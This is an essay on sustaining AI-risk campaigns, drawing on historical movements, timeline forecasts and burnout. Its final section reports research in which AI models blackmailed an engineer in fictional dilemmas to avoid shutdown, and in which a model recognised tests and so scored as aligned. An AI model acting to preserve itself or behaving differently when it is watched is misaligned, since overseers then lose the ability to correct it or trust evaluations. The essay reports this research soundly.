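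In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech written for a winter solstice gathering, Speyer argues that people deciding how bad to feel shouldn't confuse their best model's estimate of the chance of survival with their overall estimate. The model's figure may be considerably lower, because the overall estimate has to allow for everything the model leaves out.

Log odds are also a poor guide to gambles. An even chance of ending up with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. Yet the gamble's average log odds are about −8.3, against −7.6 for the guaranteed option, so someone who tried to maximise average dignity would reject the gamble. She might even avoid learning how bad things are, because finding out is a gamble of this kind.

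Yudkowsky more or less accepted this. He replied that people should aim for survival itself in the long run, and for dignity in the short run, while the chance of survival is too low for progress to show. He compared this to a gambler who expects many more bets and so stakes only a fraction of the money at a time. His account of his own career fits that reply better than it fits the post. He said that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he put the chance of survival at around 50%. One bit, which doubles the odds of survival, adds about 17 percentage points at that level but only about one when the chance is 1%. Working hardest then made sense if the aim was survival, but not if it was dignity, since a bit counts the same on the dignity scale at any time.

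So dignity is a psychological tool, and should be judged by whether it keeps people working. For some readers it did the opposite. One wrote that it amounted to giving up, and that they wouldn't fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Another said the post had brought them to tears. Others found it a relief to stop pretending that any particular plan would work. Forum commenters are not a representative sample, so their comments can't show which reaction was more common.

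### Playing to your outs

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted, at least for the sake of argument, Yudkowsky's strategy of maximising the log odds of survival, but rejected the mindset. He found the phrase about dying with dignity depressing, and when he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives.

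He proposed a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and plays on the assumption that one of them will come. Players are often tempted to limit the damage instead, which usually means losing a few turns later. If only one of the forty cards left in the deck would win the game, the player has a 2.5% chance of drawing it next and should make sure that she can use it. She keeps trying to win until the game is over, even though she knows that she will probably lose.

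A warning in Yudkowsky's post seems to apply here. He distrusted people who reason that since everyone is doomed if some assumption is false, they may as well act as though it is true. Nobody does this only once, and when they meet another unwelcome fact, they assume that away too. If a plan rests on three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1%. The plan's author is no longer planning for the real world, and will miss any luck that turns up there. Yudkowsky also thought desperate schemes tend to do harm, because their inventors dismiss every criticism by saying that the alternative is extinction.

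Ladish admitted that his framing carries this risk. He responded by distinguishing comforting assumptions from things that have to go right in any future where humanity survives. Any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to happen together, and somebody has to work on each of them. A researcher might, for instance, study how to check whether a model is deceiving its developers while doubting that governments will allow enough time to use the results. Her work will be necessary if governments do allow that time, and she can do it without assuming that they will.

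This distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply to one's own assumptions, because people who have fallen for a comforting one generally think it is necessary. Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* had a related worry. A Magic player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI, so someone who plays to the few outs she can see may wreck others she hasn't noticed. One commenter added that devising a plan that does enormous damage is far easier than devising one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh everyone the slogan had helped.

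Ladish replied that the bigger danger was people not trying to come up with good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had reduced their motivation. Ladish was confident about what worked for himself and people like him but much less sure about everyone else, which is sensible given that he was relying on one researcher's testimony. He also said that he didn't currently know of any outs, but was working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody else would find one.

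One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when neither seems to offer any chance of survival. If that's true, dignity can help people choose between plans when they see no way to survive. Otherwise, they have replaced one quantity they can't estimate with another. Speyer had considered the idea for a while without deciding whether to endorse it, and presented it to the solstice audience as just "an option".

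### From dignity to a treaty

Yudkowsky's public strategy has changed a great deal since 2022, when he predicted in his "Death with Dignity" post that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. He added that even if the more careful companies backed off, another would destroy the world a year or so later.

In 2023 MIRI began to work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It said it had "a glimmer of hope" because policymakers were discussing extinction more often and more sensibly. The same year Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary, by airstrikes on rogue datacentres. MIRI later defended its bluntness about extinction as having "the best chance of real success", which suggests it was aiming for more than dignity.

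In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky telling the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". In 2022 he had urged people to value this kind of partial result. He may have been talking to a different audience, but a reader who had adopted the dignity framing might reasonably wonder whether he still used it.

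By April 2026 he was using history to defend the idea of an AI treaty. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips that AI needs into a limited number of datacentres and allow their use only under international supervision. Some people object that this would take a global tyranny. He replies that some sceptics in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping every country from getting nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of those weapons for decades without a world dictatorship, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it while hating each other. The precedent doesn't show that an AI treaty would work. But he supplied most of the premises of the four-premise argument, and here he offers a kind of encouragement that the argument rules out.

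Yudkowsky also had a small win. When some people drafting a national ban on new datacentres asked him what he thought, he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from another country. They later added limits on chip exports. He wrote that he was still "amazed, awed, and a little humbled" that his words might have had any effect.

Lawfare's review of the book found him as pessimistic as ever. But his treaty depends on persuading governments rather than on an alignment breakthrough. So the premise that the problem is technical matters less to his present strategy than it did to his despair in 2022, though the short deadline matters just as much.

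In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asking everyone to help. MIRI now asks its supporters to contact their representatives and pledge to march in Washington. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 other people pledge too, about a hundred times as many as came to PauseAI's rally in November.

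## Years instead of generations

Organisers who will march only when 100,000 people have pledged to join need to be able to wait, as earlier campaigners usually could. Waiting was hard on those earlier campaigners, and far harder on people who were enslaved or in prison, but it gave the campaigners time to find successors, win over opponents and recover from defeats.

About 100 people signed the declaration at Seneca Falls in 1848. Charlotte Woodward, then a young glove-maker, seems to have been the only signer still alive when American women won the vote in 1920. In Britain, William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, handed the leadership to a younger MP, Thomas Fowell Buxton, in the 1820s. Wilberforce lived just long enough to hear that the bill to end slavery would pass.

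Opinion often changed too slowly for a short campaign to benefit. The House of Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791 and by only four votes in 1796, then approved it by 283 to 16 in 1807. Over those years some members changed their minds and others left Parliament. American suffragists also gained evidence as they waited. Women in Wyoming began voting after 1869, and by 1919 women had full voting rights in fifteen states. Opponents had predicted that the vote would wreck family life, but it hadn't done so in those states.

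The suffragists lost far more often than they won. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led their largest organisation, later counted 56 referendum campaigns, most of them defeats. After each defeat, they could try again only if someone still had the membership list, the office and the will to continue.

### How the National Woman's Party survived

The sociologist Verta Taylor studied how a movement survives a long period with almost no chance of winning. *Social Movement Continuity* (1989) follows American feminists from 1945 to the 1960s, when the press mocked them and few politicians would listen. Taylor focused on the National Woman's Party, which the suffragist Alice Paul had led and which had campaigned since 1923 for an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution.

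Taylor called the party an "abeyance structure", an organisation that keeps a movement alive when it cannot grow. Several features helped it do this. Many members had joined during the suffrage campaign and stayed for decades. They were deeply committed to one goal, and Paul kept tight control over how they pursued it. The party largely gave up on mass recruitment and relied on a small group of mostly white, educated and well-off women. Many were close friends, and some lived at the party's headquarters in Washington.

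This arrangement had drawbacks. An organisation of old friends is hard for anyone else to join, and the party did little to attract young, Black or working-class women. But when feminism revived in the 1960s, the new activists inherited contacts, a ready-made demand and a sense of belonging to something older. The National Organization for Women, founded in 1966, endorsed the amendment a year later, and Congress passed it in 1972.

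Congress gave the states seven years to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment. Supporters won an extension to 1982 and still finished three states short. Even this deadline was less final than the one AI campaigners fear, since Congress could move it and activists could keep arguing about it afterwards. Virginia became the thirty-eighth state to ratify in 2020, and supporters and the government have disagreed ever since about whether that counts.

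Comradeship and commitment would have helped the party's members in a campaign of any length. The contacts and the ready-made demand were useful only because the 1960s came. A group that expects the decisive events within three years can't plan to stay dormant for twenty years.

AI campaigners may already have been through some of their dormant years, though. MIRI spent most of its existence in obscurity, and the people around it developed their own vocabulary, friendships and habits of argument. Like the National Woman's Party, they were hard for outsiders to join, but they had staff, arguments and a policy demand ready when politicians became interested.

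### A simple model of waiting

A short deadline reduces a campaign's chance of winning in time. If a campaign has the same chance of winning every year, and campaigns like it take an average of 20 years to win, its chance of winning within *T* years is 1 − exp(−*T*/20).

| Years available | Chance of winning | How much faster it must move for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13.9 times |
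| 3 | 14% | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 39% | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 63% | Already above even |
| 46 | 90% | Already above even |

The last column comes from setting the chance of winning to one half. That requires an average wait of *T* divided by the natural logarithm of 2. When *T* is three years, the average wait must be about 4.3 years instead of 20, so a campaign would have to move between four and five times as fast as its predecessors to have an even chance.

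A 14% chance is about the chance of rolling a six with one die, and many people would work hard for those odds if the alternative were extinction. But someone with a 14% chance can't honestly be as confident as someone with a 90% chance, and Susan B. Anthony's claim that failure was impossible needed odds like those in the 46-year row.

The constant rate is unrealistic and probably overstates a new campaign's chances. Campaigners spend the early years finding members, money and allies, and have almost no chance of winning while they do. Suppose instead that the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same average wait of 20 years. The chance of winning within *T* years becomes 1 − exp(−π*T*²/1600), which is under 2% for the first three years and 18% for the first ten. A campaign that has already been going for ten years has a 13% chance of winning in the next three. The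 estimate for the AI campaign therefore depends on whether it began with MIRI, with the first street protests or in September 2026.

The rate can also jump. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew 142 million views on X, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the previous 36 hours to illustrate how fast politics and opinion were moving. A smooth curve fitted to the suffrage campaign would not predict such a jump. A jump in attention doesn't necessarily raise the chance of a treaty, but the two are probably related.

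Both versions of the model also assume that every campaign eventually wins. If half could never win, every percentage in the table's middle column would halve, and a campaign with three years would have a 7% chance of success.

### How long campaigns take

The 20-year average is only an assumption, and many campaigns have been much quicker. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with large aims such as removing a government or expelling an occupying army. The nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average and succeeded 53% of the time, while the violent ones lasted about nine years and succeeded 26% of the time.

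If the lengths of nonviolent campaigns vary in the same way as the waits in the simple model, and wins take as long as losses, these figures imply about a 34% chance of winning within three years, more than twice the 14% in the table. So not all campaigns take generations.

But the dataset counts a campaign only once at least 1,000 people have taken part, not from when the first activist starts work. PauseAI's largest rally would barely meet that threshold. The Filipinos who drove out Ferdinand Marcos in February 1986 had begun their mass protests two and a half years earlier, after the murder of Benigno Aquino in August 1983. Their opposition to Marcos was much older, since he had declared martial law in 1972. Abolition and suffrage look slower partly because historians count them from their first meetings.

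A nonviolent revolution also aims to bring down just one government, while an AI halt needs several governments to agree and then keep to the agreement for years. Crowds can make a country impossible to govern, and its government may fall within days once soldiers refuse to fire on them. Even so, nonviolent revolutions now succeed less often, and Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded.

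Treaty campaigns are a closer match, and some have been fast. Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and 122 countries signed a treaty in December 1997. Countries signed a ban on cluster munitions in December 2008, less than two years after the first diplomatic meeting in Oslo. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. The landmine ban has still saved many lives, because a country that gives up its own mines protects people whatever China does. But a halt to advanced AI without the United States and China would exclude nearly everyone building it.

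Agreements that include the leading powers tend to take years to prepare and then conclude quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963, only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been negotiating since 1958. Chemists first described the danger to the ozone layer in 1974. Governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals in September 1987, a little over two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer above Antarctica. By then, the chemical companies expected to make money selling substitutes.

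Three years is enough time to finish a campaign if much of the preparation has been done and something frightening happens, but very little time to both prepare and finish one.

Campaigners could also try to persuade fewer people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everybody at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view that the companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now. Persuading several thousand employees might still take less time than persuading an electorate, though a pause at two companies would not bind the others.

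### The deadline as of late 2026

Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto in November by warning of a "high risk" that AI takes over within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

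A week later, Christiano said the risk of a takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover over three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps.

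The 10% and 50% figures rest on different assumptions, but they are consistent only if he expects the danger to grow. A steady 10% risk each year would come to 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk would have to average about 25% in each of the second and third years. A campaigner who accepts these figures has no fixed date to work towards, only a growing chance each year that the campaign will already be over. Governments would also have to act some time before a takeover for their laws to make any difference.

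The latest update from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, depends heavily on METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a set of tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

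From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought it was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

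Other estimates are more spread out. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that there was a 25% chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, his median estimate for getting from there to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 25% chance of more than ten. The median researcher in the 2023 survey, which is now old, did not expect even high-level machine intelligence until 2047.

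All this could reasonably mean anything from one year to a couple of decades. The most pessimistic campaigners are planning for the short end, where their chance of success is lowest under the simple model.

### Whether the deadline keeps receding

Some people have heard before that artificial general intelligence is close. In mid-2025 Valentine, a long-standing member of the community around LessWrong, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that its members seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still felt basically the same in January 2028. Valentine expected them to say that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that artificial general intelligence was still just around the corner.

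A friend of Valentine's compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats. Valentine's parents reacted similarly to predictions of disaster, having heard when they were young that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Valentine thought the danger from AI was real, but tentatively suggested that some people were also expressing an older, more personal distress through it.

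Another part of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house. If the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, they are in just as much danger, but nobody can stay alarmed for that long, so they will end up exhausted and still sinking. Valentine thought the community had been trying to scare people into action for about two decades, with unclear results.

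In a strong objection to the date in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines expected the critical period to be around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict only a small share of the predictions. Valentine had not known this, and said that almost everyone seemed to be worrying about the next few years. More prominent forecasts had probably kept Valentine from noticing the typical ones.

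Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made so many forecasts that they are a useful test. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. An "intelligence explosion" is the rapid improvement that might follow once AI does the research. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

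| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

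Valentine's description fits the first year and a half well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's estimate had already moved later by the time the scenario came out. It kept moving later after that. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

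Then the trend reversed, and the forecast dates moved earlier. By July the pair's preliminary figure was about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved the forecast for an automated coder more than a year earlier, because AI agents were improving at programming faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the August forecast as slightly shorter again, and the forecast became much shorter in November. The change since the spring is larger than the table suggests, because a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder.

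Valentine's test is still thirteen months away, but its condition, that the situation still feels basically like mid-2025, looks very unlikely to hold. It already doesn't feel that way at the end of 2026. AI companies' systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which is one reason Christiano became more worried. The comparison to a Shepard tone, which only seems to rise, fails because AI really has become much more capable.

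That doesn't settle whether catastrophe is near. AI could keep improving quickly for ten years without taking over, and the people who expected disaster in 2027 would then have been warning of it for a decade. Valentine's point about exhaustion would apply to them even though AI had advanced faster than most people predicted. It is also unwise to tie one's morale to a date that moved back by about two years and then forward again within eighteen months.

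### What a deadline does to people

In a reply to Valentine, Kokotajlo said that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen, which had not happened between 2020 and 2024. When his group published its new forecast in November 2026, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

Others have had to stop work for a while. In September the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, had taken leave or received specialist counselling for mental health difficulties. In *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, a South Korean newspaper article about the report, 이 (2026) writes that four people familiar with the matter blamed both the intense testing before each new model's release and the unexpectedly rapid progress of the technology. They did not say how many staff had such problems before, so it is hard to tell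 how unusual this is. An outsider also cannot separate the effects of fear about the future from those of overwork, which makes people ill in other jobs too.

A short deadline makes rest seem harder to justify. Three months off is about 8% of a three-year campaign but half a percent of a 46-year one. Thomas Clarkson could stay away for about a decade and still come back in time to help win. An alignment researcher who did the same in 2026 would return in 2036, long after the date many of her colleagues are working towards.

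It doesn't follow that she should work without rest. Suppose that doing so gets her 30% more done, but she has to stop completely after a year, with 1.3 years' worth of work finished. A colleague who works at a normal pace overtakes her after about sixteen months and has produced more than twice as much by the end of the third year. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones a sprint makes sense only if the deadline is very close. One reply to Valentine similarly advised people to relax now and sprint nearer the end, unless they really believed the end was less than two years away. By November 2026 some well-informed people did believe that.

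Training suffers as well. A doctorate takes around five years, and a new researcher may need one or two before she is much use. If her supervisor expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027, teaching her looks like a waste of time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that safety researchers with shrinking timelines are reluctant even to write papers. Neglecting teaching and writing may be rational for each researcher, but if the forecast is wrong, the field will reach 2032 with few trained successors and badly documented results.

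A deadline can also help. It gives people a reason to stop perfecting a plan and try it, and it can make a dull task feel important. AIDS activists who were dying worked under deadlines at least this short. Some people seem almost unaffected by deadlines. One of Valentine's commenters had worked as hard as possible since about 2015 and expected to work about as hard if timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by fifteen. The commenter's periods of burnout had more to do with working conditions than with forecasts.

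### A short window or a long war

Organisers disagree about how far ahead to plan. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (November 2026), Gates argued that the window for slowing AI is probably short and that too few people are acting on this. Gates, who previously worked full-time in grassroots advocacy, said that more money would be useful in weeks rather than months. Underfunded groups can get used to scarcity and miss chances to do something ambitious.

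But Gates also pointed out that grassroots work and moving money take time, and that turning money into results takes more. If the window closes within a year, a donation made this month might pay for an organiser who is only starting to be effective by then. That is a reason to give quickly, but also to doubt how much the gift can achieve.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US advises people to settle in for a long war. She has seen new volunteers become frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and hope for a viral video instead. She suspects that many people keep going by telling themselves they only have to last three years, after which they will either have succeeded or be dead. Some are so burnt out that they begin to see an upside to dying. Elmore wants them to live good lives while they contribute. When people object that this abandons anyone who expects AI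 within three years, she asks whether those who feel the most urgency are really working on that possibility or just panicking about it.

Her long war is short compared with earlier campaigns such as the suffragists'. The strategy she defends would take three to six years, with benefits along the way. In the simple model, six years gives a 26% chance of success.

Suppose, in the same model, that an organiser thinks she is equally likely to have three years or twenty. Doubling the campaign's pace would raise its chance of winning from 14% to 26% if she has three years, and from 63% to 86% if she has twenty. The gain is nearly twice as large in the longer case, which seems to favour Elmore. But with twenty years she could do much of the work later, which she could not do with three. That favours doing whatever might produce results soon, while protecting the few things that cannot be built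 quickly, such as experienced staff and trust between people.

PauseAI began holding protests in 2023, when hardly anyone came. Because its organisers kept going, they already had local groups when concern about AI rose in the autumn of 2026.

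## A technical problem that persuasion cannot solve

Local groups can turn public alarm into rallies, letters and perhaps laws, but engineers can't learn from any of these how to make a very capable AI system pursue the right goal.

If everyone in Britain had become an abolitionist overnight in 1787, the country could have ended its slave trade the next day, because nobody had to invent anything to stop it. In practice, Parliament had to send the navy to enforce its ban, and in 1833 it set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners, but these were problems of law, money and will. If everyone became convinced tomorrow that AI might kill them, they could stop building it, but they still wouldn't know how to build it safely, and even a laboratory where everyone cares about alignment can fail at it.

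Campaigners on AI risk lack a kind of confidence that many earlier campaigners had. The American abolitionist minister Theodore Parker wrote in 1853 that he could not see the whole arc of the moral universe, but was sure it bent towards justice. His claim was about people, who can recognise a wrong if someone keeps pointing it out. It gives no reason to expect that an engineering problem has a solution, or one that researchers can find in time. Campaigners could convince the whole world that AI is dangerous and still be killed by it if researchers don't solve the technical problem.

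Persuasion about AI risk has sometimes worked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago his sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents escaped containment and solved famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. Each person the suffragists persuaded brought the vote closer. People persuaded of AI risk may support a treaty or take up research, but persuading them does not make the technical problem any easier.

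Technical work also has advantages that a moral campaign often lacks. Experiments are absorbing, and they produce partial results that other people can build on. A breakthrough can come suddenly, without majority support, and opponents can't repeal it. If someone discovered a cheap and reliable way to align AI, a company that had never worried about extinction might adopt it just to improve its product.

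### AIDS activists and the search for a drug

AIDS treatment activism is the closest precedent among the five campaigns, because public sympathy could not stop a virus. ACT UP held its first demonstration on Wall Street in March 1987, days after the US government approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, which cost about $10,000 a year. In October 1988, more than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can be sold.

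Meanwhile, some members were teaching themselves immunology and statistics, with help from a chemist called Iris Long. They brought detailed proposals to meetings with officials. One was the "parallel track", which would let people who couldn't join a drug trial take the experimental drug while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who ran much of the government's AIDS research, backed the idea in 1989. Activists later won seats on the committees that planned trials. In 1992 the FDA adopted rules that let it approve drugs for deadly diseases on early evidence, such as a rise in the number of immune cells, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

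By 1993 the activists had won a great deal, but they still had no drug that worked for long. That April, the first results came out from Concorde, a British and French trial of 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Half took AZT immediately and half waited until they became ill. After three years, 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died. Taking the drug early had made no difference to these outcomes, even though it had raised patients' immune cell counts, the measure that activists had urged regulators to rely on.

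The sociologist Deborah Gould, a former member of ACT UP in Chicago, describes the despair of these years in *Moving Politics* (2009). Members had believed that their activism could save the lives of people they knew, and those people kept dying. ACT UP had taught its members to turn grief into anger and anger into action, which made it hard to admit feeling hopeless. Members who lost hope often felt guilty and alone, and many drifted away. In Gould's account, despair was only part of the problem, and the group might have held together better if members had been able to talk about it.

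Effective treatment arrived less than three years after the Concorde trial. The FDA approved the first protease inhibitor, a drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to reproduce, in December 1995, and two more the following March. Taken with two older drugs, a protease inhibitor suppressed the virus so well that standard tests often couldn't find it. AIDS deaths in the United States fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997.

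Rough arithmetic shows why drugs that had disappointed separately worked well together. Suppose HIV infects 100 million cells a day in one patient and miscopies any given letter of its genome three times in every 100,000. If one mutation is enough to defeat a drug, that mutation appears about 3,000 times a day. Two particular mutations appear together about once every eleven days, and three about once in a thousand years. AZT, the drug that failed in Concorde, was part of some of the first successful combinations. Anyone who judged it by its 1993 results would have underrated its potential.

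Researchers worked out the structure of HIV's protease enzyme in 1989, and chemists at several companies then designed drugs to fit it. Demonstrations could not have done this, but activists had helped to win more money for AIDS research, and the FDA approved one of the new drugs, indinavir, in 42 days. Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, helped to design a trial of another, ritonavir, that let patients keep taking their existing medicines. If the new treatments accounted for most of the fall in deaths, each month of delay would have meant around 2,000 more American deaths.

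Activists sometimes disagreed about what would help. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to require a larger trial before approving the first protease inhibitor, which infuriated others who wanted the drug immediately. Persistence also did not guarantee success. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later, researchers had still not produced one good enough to license, though they were working on the same virus as the drug researchers and with the same urgency.

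### Laws passed and danger reduced

AIDS activists could count the dead, but campaigners on AI risk have no such number. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, pointed out the lack of one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), where he advised the field against trying to become a popular movement. He thinks movements hold together by making specific demands and tracking whether they get them. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see a fall in the risk of extinction.

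Leicht also complains that useful demands keep changing. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand two years later. So would one built around a fixed amount of computing power, because developers keep changing how they use it. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand within a week, but supporters who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Leicht expected a mass movement to cling to old demands or drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs and the environment.

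The Treatment Action Group's history supports his point about measurement. In 1992 the group moved from demanding faster access to drugs to demanding better basic research, and it could justify the change by saying that people were still dying on the drugs they had. Members argued bitterly over tactics, but none doubted what the number of deaths meant.

Leicht's argument is weaker against the simplest demand, that governments stop the most advanced AI development. That demand does not go out of date every time a company finds a new training method, although the treaty defining what they must stop would need regular revision. But even a campaign with one stable demand would have trouble telling whether it had made anyone safer along the way.

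Some results are easy to count. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Leicht himself credits popular opposition to the ban. That September California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These results gave the people who worked on the campaigns good evidence that their efforts had an effect. The California law also qualifies as a "small win" under the definition of the psychologist Karl Weick, who made the phrase popular in a 1984 article and required only that a win be concrete, complete and moderately important.

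But the small wins of earlier campaigns, such as the Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806, usually showed that the campaigners had some power and also reduced the harm. A law that makes companies publish safety plans clearly shows that campaigners have some power. It reduces the harm only if the plans are good and the companies follow them, and nobody can yet measure by how much. Leicht adds that some apparent wins could be harmful. If pressure led companies to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally, campaigners might celebrate even though outsiders could no longer see the most dangerous systems.

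This makes small wins a weaker source of endurance, but they still help. An organiser can take a list of laws as evidence that she can influence a legislature, but not as evidence that her children are safer than they were last year.

### Alignment research at the end of 2026

Researchers do have measurements, and some have improved a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic found that models across the industry sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behavior out of its Claude models.

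The first and most obvious method, showing a model thousands of dilemmas similar to the test in which the AI behaved well, reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI refused to behave badly, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test, with a human user facing an ethical dilemma and the AI giving thoughtful advice. It worked as well as the best examples modelled on the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. In another experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

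These are real improvements, and it was not obvious beforehand that teaching a model reasons would work better than giving it examples. Kutasov and colleagues also explain how a low rate of misbehavior on a test can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than later models. The training had fixed the model's behavior on the test and made the underlying problem harder to detect.

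Sonnet 4.5 also showed another way that a score could mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0%. But the model had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. As with the immune cell counts in Concorde, the score had improved without showing whether the outcome that mattered had improved too.

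Interpretability researchers could catch this because they didn't have to take the model's behaviour at face value. They originally wanted to explain a neural network completely, as an engineer might explain an engine. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was now concentrating on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months, since a complete explanation had proved difficult. DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. The shift is partly due to urgency, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more.

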